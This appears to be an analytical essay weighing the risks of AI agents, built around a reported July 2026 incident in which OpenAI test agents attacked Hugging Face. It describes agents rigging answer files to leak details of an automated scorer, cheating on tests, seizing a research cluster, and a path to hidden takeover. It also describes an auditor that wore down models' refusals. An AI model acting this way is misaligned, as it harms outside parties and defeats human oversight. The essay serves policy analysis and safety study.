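A firm can reduce this danger by controlling how agents send data out, as well as controlling the database. It could let agents email only existing customers, hold messages for an hour, or require approval before anything becomes public. These limits leave fewer ways for data to get out, but they don't cap the harm from one approved message to the wrong person.

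### What insurers do when they cannot price the risk

Outsiders who are harmed can sue the firm, which is one reason firms buy insurance. Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI, and insurers covered it by default. For example, the law firm Fenwick says cyber policies could pay for data breaches involving AI, and technology policies could pay for software failures. Insurers are now adding explicit terms about AI, and these exclude it more often than they include it.

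In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wordings many insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures people or damages their property. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article for US insurance agents, says insurers had already shown great interest. One exclusion, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI.

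The exclusions define generative AI to include any system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text and code. A language model that runs an agent fits this definition, so an insurer could probably use the exclusion even if the harm came from the agent's actions rather than from anything a person read.

General liability insurance covers harm to others, so the exclusion would not change what the firm pays to repair its own database. To recover that cost, the firm would have to claim on a different policy. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says that cyber or property insurance may cover lost business when, for example, an AI failure disrupts a logistics platform. A firm should therefore check which of its policies, if any, cover each type of loss its agents could cause.

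Insurers normally deal with unknown losses by setting a maximum payment, which works much like a cap on access. A shared fault undermines this, because many customers can claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms that all use the same model, with a limit of $1 million each. One fault could cost it $10 billion. If the yearly chance of such a fault is one in 10,000, the insurer needs $100 a year from each firm to cover the average loss. If the chance is one in 100, it needs $10,000. An insurer that can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth may prefer not to sell the cover.

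The exclusions are therefore evidence that insurers are uncertain, but not that they expect large losses. It is also unclear how many customers the exclusions affect. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that AI exclusions lead the changes in insurers' filings, but an insurer that files an optional form doesn't have to add it to every policy. Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co told Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication of how widely insurers adopt the exclusions.

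### Can worst-case thinking justify anything?

All of these precautions cost money, and some of them protect against dangers that nobody can describe. In *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), the security expert Schneier criticises people who imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. He says they ignore the benefits of the thing they fear and expect its supporters to prove that a disaster is impossible.

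Schneier's most serious complaint is that the same reasoning can support opposite conclusions. Someone could oppose a nuclear plant because it might melt down, or support it because a power shortage might lead to anarchy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which rule out any action that might cause serious harm. Doing nothing might also cause serious harm, so these versions rule out every option. A hospital might likewise refuse to use AI agents because they could corrupt its records, or rush to use them because tired staff could overlook a dangerous prescription.

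*Nightmare Scenario* (Evans, 2012) gives the "1% doctrine" attributed to former US vice president Dick Cheney as a clear example of worst-case thinking. Under this doctrine, the government should treat a 1% chance of some threats as a certainty. The correction for flawed analyses instead multiplies a 1% chance by the probability of disaster.

Ord and colleagues consider whether their argument would still prohibit everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that nobody knows how it could happen, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. Agents are different, because people know several ways they can cause damage.

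*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection about tiny probabilities doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. It also argues that decision-makers have to use rough, disputed estimates when doing nothing is also a choice. That is reasonable, but the reply depends on the estimates being roughly right, and people's answers about extinction can change enormously with the format of the question.

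Schneier's objection still applies to the least certain number in the correction, the probability of disaster if the analysis is flawed. Someone can choose one in ten to justify banning an agent, or one in a million to justify selling it. A fair comparison also has to make the same correction for the alternative. If the firm keeps people merging its records by hand, its estimate of their mistakes could be wrong too, although years of experience make a large error in that estimate less likely.

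Much of this argument is unnecessary when a cap places little burden on the firm. Limiting an agent to a daily list of records, for example, may be justified by the ordinary failures it prevents alone. A ban on agents sending any email would be much harder to justify this way. The firm would need to estimate how often a message causes serious harm and what it would lose by having people write every message themselves.

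## Are the risks of AI agents overstated or underestimated?

All sides accept that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to. Some commentators blame careless testing and think talk of rogue machines exaggerates the danger. Others see the attack as a big step towards people losing control of AI. A third group expects more accidents but thinks institutions can adapt.

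### Does bad engineering make the risk smaller?

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks the headlines about rogue machines misrepresented the attack. Khlaaf says OpenAI sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented it completely. In Khlaaf's view, attributing autonomy or intent to the models helps the company by excusing the mistake and making the product look unstoppable.

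Other specialists also fault the engineering. In interviews for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, said OpenAI should probably have "air gapped" the tests, leaving them no connection to outside networks, and Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that OpenAI had not already been monitoring agents' whole sequences of actions. The social scientist Hannes Cools, quoted by Governance Intelligence, points out that people chose to switch off the safeguards.

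An air gap would have blocked the agents' route to Hugging Face, but it would not have stopped them from looking for ways to cheat. Many agents in ordinary use also need the internet to do their jobs.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour is appearing in several developers' models. The companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to get rid of it but have not managed to. One company's faulty sandbox can't explain that pattern, or why all four models in AuthorizationBench overreached. Hobbhahn added that the science is too immature to show whether the behaviour is inevitable.

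Even if Khlaaf is right about the cause, a forecast has to include the chance that companies will be careless again. Suppose proper safeguards make an attack 100 times less likely, but companies leave them off in one test out of 20. The average risk per test falls by a factor of about 17, not 100, and 84% of the remaining risk comes from the unprotected tests.

OpenAI's record gives some reason to expect more carelessness. Its staff had seen the message board and let testing resume. The company had also been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Stack. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such conduct is grounds for more alarm because companies that mishandle today's agents can't be trusted to regulate themselves as AI becomes more capable.

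Calling the problem bad engineering therefore mainly identifies who should fix it. It is also a reason to lower the risk forecast, because a company can install an air gap or a monitor now, without waiting for researchers to solve alignment. But the forecast should fall only as far as companies actually install such safeguards.

### Crash tests without seatbelts

In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) compares the most worrying incidents to crash tests of cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes. Many of those crashes would have killed a real passenger, but that would not prove that cars are inherently unsafe.

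The crash-test comparison is a fair warning against using July's attack to estimate how often commercial agents will attack someone. OpenAI later found that its standard product set-up can make such behaviour over 100 times rarer. But unlike a crash test, which harms only dummies, OpenAI's test harmed another company. Saxe says AI companies have run tests like this for years, so a forecast should also include the danger of running them. Agents have also overreached in ordinary products, as when Summer Yue's agent deleted emails.

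Hanania also argues that the risks of new technologies outside medicine usually become apparent quickly. Cars, railways and aeroplanes, for example, killed people soon after they were invented. This is a good reason to expect frequent failures to appear early, but it is much less reassuring about rare disasters, which may not happen for decades. Agents are also changing too fast for last year's experience to be a test of this year's models. And some risks, such as the effects of microplastics in the human body, take a long time to understand even when the technology is widespread.

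### Can a transcript show what an agent intends?

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to how people have read the agents' written reasoning. He describes an agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly gets the next step from a language model and carries it out. Studies have found that models sometimes invent plausible explanations, so a model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Models have also learned from many stories about AI running amok, so they may write dramatic lines because such lines fit the genre.

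AISI's replays support the first point. Mythos 5's stated reason for its attack was that the target was simulated, but in the replays it also attacked when it had evidence that the target was real. A fix based on the stated reason would have been the wrong one.

However, some of the evidence from July does not depend on the agents' stated reasons. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, describes how agents learned about the automated scorer. Each agent submitted its answer in a file for the scorer to read. Some agents rigged the file so that opening it sent information about the scorer to the message board. The first rigged files revealed only that something had read them, while later ones captured parts of the command the scorer had run. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so the information could help only the other agents.

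These are recorded actions, and they built on one another over several days. A reader of Newport's blog defends describing them in terms of goals and beliefs because this produces testable predictions. For example, if the agents had not "believed" that the scorer would check their methods, they would probably have submitted the answers they already had. Researchers could rerun the test with a note that no such check exists. They can't do this with the main model from July because OpenAI has withdrawn it. Cotra considers the withdrawal a loss to science.

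Newport first explained the "swarm" as a standard technique in which one agent hands parts of its job to others. Newport corrected this on 1 September, because OpenAI had started many hundreds of separate agents. The correction weakens the claim that the cooperation was routine, but the cooperation is less surprising given that OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate.

Much of the risk also remains even if the objection is right. Newport expects long-running agents to do unpredictable things and cause damage whether or not they have intentions, and a firm that loses its database loses the same amount either way. Intentions matter more for predicting what an agent will do next. A confused agent is unlikely to hide from investigators for months, but one that reliably pursues a goal might.

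Part of the disagreement over whether the agent went "rogue" is about what the word means. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had not gone rogue because it did what OpenAI asked, although it cheated to do so. Hobbhahn calls it rogue because it went far beyond what OpenAI intended, and doesn't claim that it had malicious goals of its own.

### Warnings that advertise the product

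Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, argues that OpenAI's apology was also an advertisement, because it presented the models as so capable that they had hacked a real company by accident. OpenAI then brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme for defensive tools, and an expected stock market flotation gave it another reason to impress people. Klonick calls this "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to sell its products. Klonick does not suggest that OpenAI staged the attack.

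A company's motive is a reason to check its story but doesn't make the story false. Hugging Face detected the attack and described it as the work of autonomous agents before OpenAI admitted anything. OpenAI's first statement made the incident look smaller by suggesting that far fewer agents had taken part than an outside investigation later found.

People who warn of risks can have interests too. Cotra's employer, METR, wants AI companies to join a voluntary programme of outside assessments, and Cotra used the Dwarkesh Podcast interview to invite job applications. These interests don't prove Cotra wrong, just as the flotation doesn't prove OpenAI wrong.

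Klonick's main concern is that a mistaken account of the incident will lead to the wrong law. The day after OpenAI's admission, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick says the bill addresses machines that are too powerful, when the actual problem was that a company disabled its own safeguards and exposed an outsider to harm.

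The timeline mostly supports this. OpenAI could stop its agents but didn't know it needed to, and a kill switch doesn't solve that problem. But the bill would also require companies to report safety incidents, a measure Klonick favours. The essay appeared on 29 July, before the public knew about the message board or the 700 agents. Its claim that the models escaped because "someone left the door open" explains how they got out but not why so many joined an attack.

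### How close did July come to an AI takeover?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in Fortune a week after OpenAI's admission that the attack was a turning point because AI conceived, planned and carried it out (Toner, 2026). Cotra went much further in August, writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a complete AI takeover, as Platformer reported.

Cotra was using a scale that runs from the typical cheating of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit the tests it had to pass, to a takeover. What happened in July seemed to Cotra to be past the middle of that scale, which does not mean that a takeover is 50% likely. The scale has no units, and the second half could be far harder than the first. It also mostly measures what agents try to do and how well they cooperate, not whether they could defeat a government.

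Cotra's reasons are more useful than the number. The first is that agents have kept up their schemes for longer over time. A year earlier, agents' cheating typically lasted minutes, and METR's assessment in early 2026 described attempts lasting hours. In July agents worked on schemes for five days, and some of these would have needed longer to succeed. The agents also gathered resources with no particular use in mind. For instance, they worked to improve their internet access because it might help the group later.

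Cotra worried most about the agents' cooperation, because agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of success. But many of these agents had already seen a forbidden answer and expected to fail. Before one such experiment, an agent wrote in its reasoning that its prospects were "already near zero". Some agents with more to lose refused. So the agents who cooperated often sacrificed little, and the evidence that they were altruistic depends heavily on the written reasoning that Newport distrusts. Their experiments helped the group whatever their motives were.

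Cotra is most reassured by the fact that the agents paid almost no attention to people. They made little effort to deceive human overseers, and the agents that later took over an OpenAI research cluster were so conspicuous that security staff soon stopped them. Cotra doubts that this will last. The agents tried to fool an automated scorer because a published paper described one. Cotra thinks they would probably have tried to fool people if the paper had described human checkers. That is a guess, but the same models can discuss human behaviour in detail when asked.

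The path to a takeover that Cotra describes starts with a hidden operation inside an AI company and ends with control of governments and armies that have come to depend on the company's systems. If the path has five steps, and each has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of a takeover by this path is about 3%. If each step has a 90% chance, it is about 59%. So two people who agree about July can still give very different probabilities of a takeover.

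People who doubt this path often ask how anyone could miss such an operation. Cotra answers that companies are handing so much work to agents that a few thousand extra ones might not stand out. Agents also make many innocent mistakes, so a misleading report would look like another such mistake. Platformer notes that even the outside investigators could not rule out that the AI they used for their analysis had misled them.

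### Are abilities growing faster than safeguards?

Cotra's case depends partly on agents gaining capability and access faster than people learn to control them. METR's measurements of task length and Stein's study of the tools that people download for agents are good evidence for the first part of this claim, that agents are becoming more capable and gaining more access.

Safeguards have also improved. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) write in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* that models have become much better at resisting prompt injection over the last few years. A test by Anthropic implies that replacing human approval with the company's automatic classifier would cut the number of dangerous commands that get through by a factor of nearly eight.

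Nobody has measured safeguards over time in a way that allows a direct comparison with agents' abilities. If the number of actions agents take grows tenfold in a year, the hazard per action must fall at least tenfold to keep the number of harmful sequences from rising. Even then, the damage can rise if each agent also gains wider access. If switching from people to a classifier cut the hazard eightfold, it would almost make up for one year of that growth, but a company can make the switch only once.

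Measuring agents' abilities is also becoming difficult. Cotra says that agents soon solve nearly all the possible tasks in a test, while the impossible ones usually reveal little. To rule out a hidden operation, an analyst would need an upper limit on what the best agents can do, and neither kind of task provides one.

### Accidents, genies and slow institutions

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes the attack as serious but almost welcome. It draws on Perrow's idea that accidents in complex systems are bound to happen, and adds that people learn from them.

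Its model is the Morris worm of November 1988. Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He intended only to measure the size of the network, but a bug made the program spread so fast that it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. System administrators who knew one another improvised a defence overnight. The incident led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, which began with four part-time workers. Building a wider network of such teams took until about 2005.

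The Foundation for American Innovation sees July's attack as another accident that did little damage and left a readable record, and it wants response teams for agents rather than bans on kinds of experiment. Perrow instead suggested that society might redesign or abandon some technologies. The Foundation answers that society may accept an accident if it costs less than rebuilding the system. That reasoning works as long as accidents do little damage and are easy to see. Cotra fears that the next serious one will be damaging and hard to see, because agents will have learned to hide it. The two sides are closer on timing. The Foundation also warns that criminals will build swarms on purpose, and that this time nobody has nearly two decades to prepare.

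Schneier and Raghavan compare agents to genies, which grant a wish literally and ruin the person who made it. Asked to save money on a phone plan, an agent might cancel the plan. This kind of failure doesn't require malice, and a filter for bad instructions won't prevent it because the instruction was fine. In a companion essay, *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, they propose measuring the gap between what people ask for and what they mean. For example, a friend asked to fetch coffee knows without being told not to take a cup from a stranger. They expect companies to narrow the gap once a benchmark makes it visible.

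The comparison to a genie that misunderstands a wish describes many ordinary losses well, and AuthorizationBench already measures something close to this kind of failure. It fits the July attack less well, because agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A better grasp of what people mean would not stop an agent that understands the request and does something else anyway.

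*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) takes another middle position, on the speed of AI's effects. Its authors expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will adopt them more slowly. They want other defences besides alignment, and say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

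The argument goes back to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which found that safety-critical fields lag decades behind the latest methods. One reason is that failures there are hard to foresee. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades and sums up the preparations for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track".

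Slow adoption limits the damage agents can do in hospitals or power stations, but it offers far less protection inside AI companies, which adopt their own models first and give them powerful tools. July's attack began there, as does Cotra's path to a takeover. The downloads in Stein's study suggest that software firms have also adopted agents quickly. Analysts should therefore estimate adoption separately for each industry.

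The camps agree on some points. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) is a joint statement from both sides, including the one that produced *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. According to a summary, it predicts that AI will keep failing at some routine tasks and stay unsuitable for work that demands high reliability until at least 2029. Such unreliability should slow adoption, but it also causes ordinary losses wherever people adopt agents anyway.

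### What ANCHOR's severity scores measure

*ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026), which tests whether a determined criminal could get an agent's help, reports some of the most alarming numbers about agents. For three of the eight models tested, 78% to 83% of runs scored above 70 out of 100 for severity, a range that Song and Qi associate with mass casualties or billion-dollar losses.

Song and Qi started with US court records and picked out crimes in which a computer would have been useful. An AI auditor, which they had trained on examples of manipulative and callous behaviour, then played the criminal and split each crime into smaller jobs for the agent. If the agent refused, the auditor could reword the job, divide it further or build up an innocent-looking context first. The software also returned the session to the last point where the agent had cooperated.

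Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every task when asked directly, but the auditor's persistence eventually got it to cooperate on all 30 tasks in the main test, after an average of about 20 turns. The other seven models also ended with a refusal rate of zero.

Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored how much the agent had helped with the crime and, separately, how much harm the agent's plans and programs could enable. The severity score assumed that the criminal's project worked, because Gemini had to rate the impact "when the artifacts are being successfully deployed and being continuously maintained". Nobody put any of the projects into operation, and a language model simulated the email, databases and cloud services that the agents used.

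The judge's scale is also unclear. Its instructions equate a score of 100 with losses of hundreds of millions of dollars or thousands of deaths, but elsewhere the paper links scores of only 40 to 55 to losses of hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. When Song and Qi gave Haiku a more realistic set of workplace files and applications, its average severity score rose from 66 to 84, although its score for helping with the crime fell from 99 to 88. With 30 tasks per model, a result of 80% is consistent with a true rate of about 63% to 90%, before allowing for mistakes by the judge.

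To turn severity into a forecast, an analyst would need to know how many criminals will try, how often the agent's work will function in practice, and how often banks, police or AI companies will stop it. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a crime that would cause $100 million in losses if it succeeded. The average annual loss is $100 million if one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and $1 million if one in 100,000 does, but the severity score is the same in both cases. The analyst would also have to subtract the harm the same criminals could have done without an agent.

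Researchers could use the court records to check the judge. Many of the records should include the losses from the original crime, so researchers could give the judge descriptions of those crimes and compare its estimates with the actual losses.

Song and Qi's result on refusals is much stronger than their result on severity. It shows that a model's refusal of a direct request is little evidence of what it will do for someone who keeps trying. Hanania's comparison with crash tests doesn't refute that finding, because the models still had their ordinary training to refuse. But the test concerns misuse, with a malicious user pushing the agent throughout, so it provides almost no evidence about whether agents would attack someone without orders.

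### Different harms and different remedies

Much of the dispute is about which harm matters most. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, oliviahelens accepts that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. However, oliviahelens objects that they have answered the wrong question, because AI might still change human life more than any earlier technology.

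| Who | Harm they mainly discuss | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Klonick | Companies' carelessness hurting outsiders | Incident reports, audits, liability, security standards for tests |
| Newport | Damage from unsupervised agents | An end to such experiments, strict liability |
| Schneier and Raghavan | Agents that ignore what people mean | A regular benchmark |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Deliberate attacks by swarms | Response teams, no bans on kinds of experiment |
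| Kapoor and colleagues | AI's risks to society in general | Resilience, institutional reform |
| Cotra | AI takeover | Training that doesn't reward cheating, outside checks on companies |

People's level of alarm about AI agents does not reliably predict what they want done. Newport, who thinks talk of plotting machines is close to malpractice, wants companies to stop these experiments. Cotra, who fears a takeover, wants the tests to continue in more secure conditions, because otherwise nobody will know what the models can do. Klonick and Cotra both want outsiders to check the companies' practices, although they disagree about what the July attack means.

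Other disagreements are about facts that researchers could establish, such as whether changing an agent's information about the scorer changes its behaviour, how often agents attack with normal safeguards on, and whether an agent can hide from a real security team. The companies have most of the models and records needed for this work.

### Who has to prove what?

When evidence is incomplete, the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on anyone proposing drastic measures. In oliviahelens's summary, they argue that measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Cotra puts more of the burden on AI companies, arguing that they should make the case that their training and use of AI are safe and let outside experts check it.

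The cost of a precaution determines how much proof it needs. Suppose a test might cause a $10 billion loss, and each of two precautions would halve the chance of it. Disconnecting the test from the internet costs $1 million, so it is worth doing if the chance of the loss is above one in 5,000. Banning the test costs $1 billion in lost research, so the chance would have to be above one in five. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% should support the first and oppose the second. (This leaves out aversion to very large losses, which would lower both thresholds.)

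Precautions that are hard to undo also need more evidence. Klonick cites website cookie notices, which persist even though people know they achieve little. A law that expires after two years unless legislators renew it needs less proof than a permanent one.

Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade, and different parties can hold the two duties here. People who want to ban a kind of agent should have to show that the ban would do more good than harm. But outsiders can't show that, or the opposite, without knowing how many runs there were, how often agents overreached and which safeguards were on. Only the companies have that information, so it is reasonable to make them produce it, even if supporters of a ban still have to justify the ban.
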